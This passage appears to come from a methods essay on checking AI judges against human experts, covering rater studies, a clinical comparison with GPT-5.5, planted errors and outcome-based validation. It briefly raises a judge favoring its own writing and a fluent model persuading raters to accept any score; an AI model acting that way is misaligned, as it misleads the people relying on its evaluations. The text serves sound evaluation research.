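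In a test by Cooper and colleagues, up to six people rated 52 critiques and then discussed them. On their weighted measure of distance, GPT-5 differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by 0.206 but from the group's final average by 0.169. Some of what had looked like error by GPT-5 was therefore probably error in those first ratings. The human raters' first scores were still closer to the final average than GPT-5's were, so this does not show that GPT-5 was the better judge. GPT-5 was also a 2025 model, and later ones have improved.

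The physicians in the clinical study could also have been wrong about some answers. Half of their submissions took about two minutes or less, which leaves little time to check two answers on five criteria. In the main analysis, they rated source quality without seeing the citations. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. The physicians may therefore have undervalued short answers, and GPT-5.5 may have been partly right to favor its own answers more than they did. But a bias toward its own writing would have produced the same disagreement, so the rankings alone can't show which judgments were right.

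When an automated judge and the experts disagree, deciding which is right requires independent evidence. For factual claims, researchers can plant errors in some answers and count how many the judge and the experts each find. They can also give the disputed answers to another specialist, who has time to look up the sources and isn't told who gave which verdict. The specialist should check some undisputed answers as well, because the judge and the experts can make the same mistake. For example, a judge trained on medical textbooks from 1980 would have agreed with physicians of the time who recommended bed rest for back pain, advice that has since been abandoned.

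Measured outcomes are an even better standard. Wen and colleagues found that a trained model picked the better of two research methods more often than panels of researchers did. Their comparison was small, but it is the right kind of evidence because published test results determined which picks were correct. A judge trained to match the researchers' votes would have been about as inaccurate as the researchers.

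Philosophical arguments have no such results to check against, so the best available evidence is whether experts accept the judge's reasons. Researchers could show raters the judge's explanation for a disputed score and record how often the raters change their minds. Since a fluent model might persuade raters to accept any score, some raters should instead see an explanation that the judge was asked to write for a score it had not given. If the raters accept the real explanations much more often than the invented ones, the real ones probably identify something that the raters missed.
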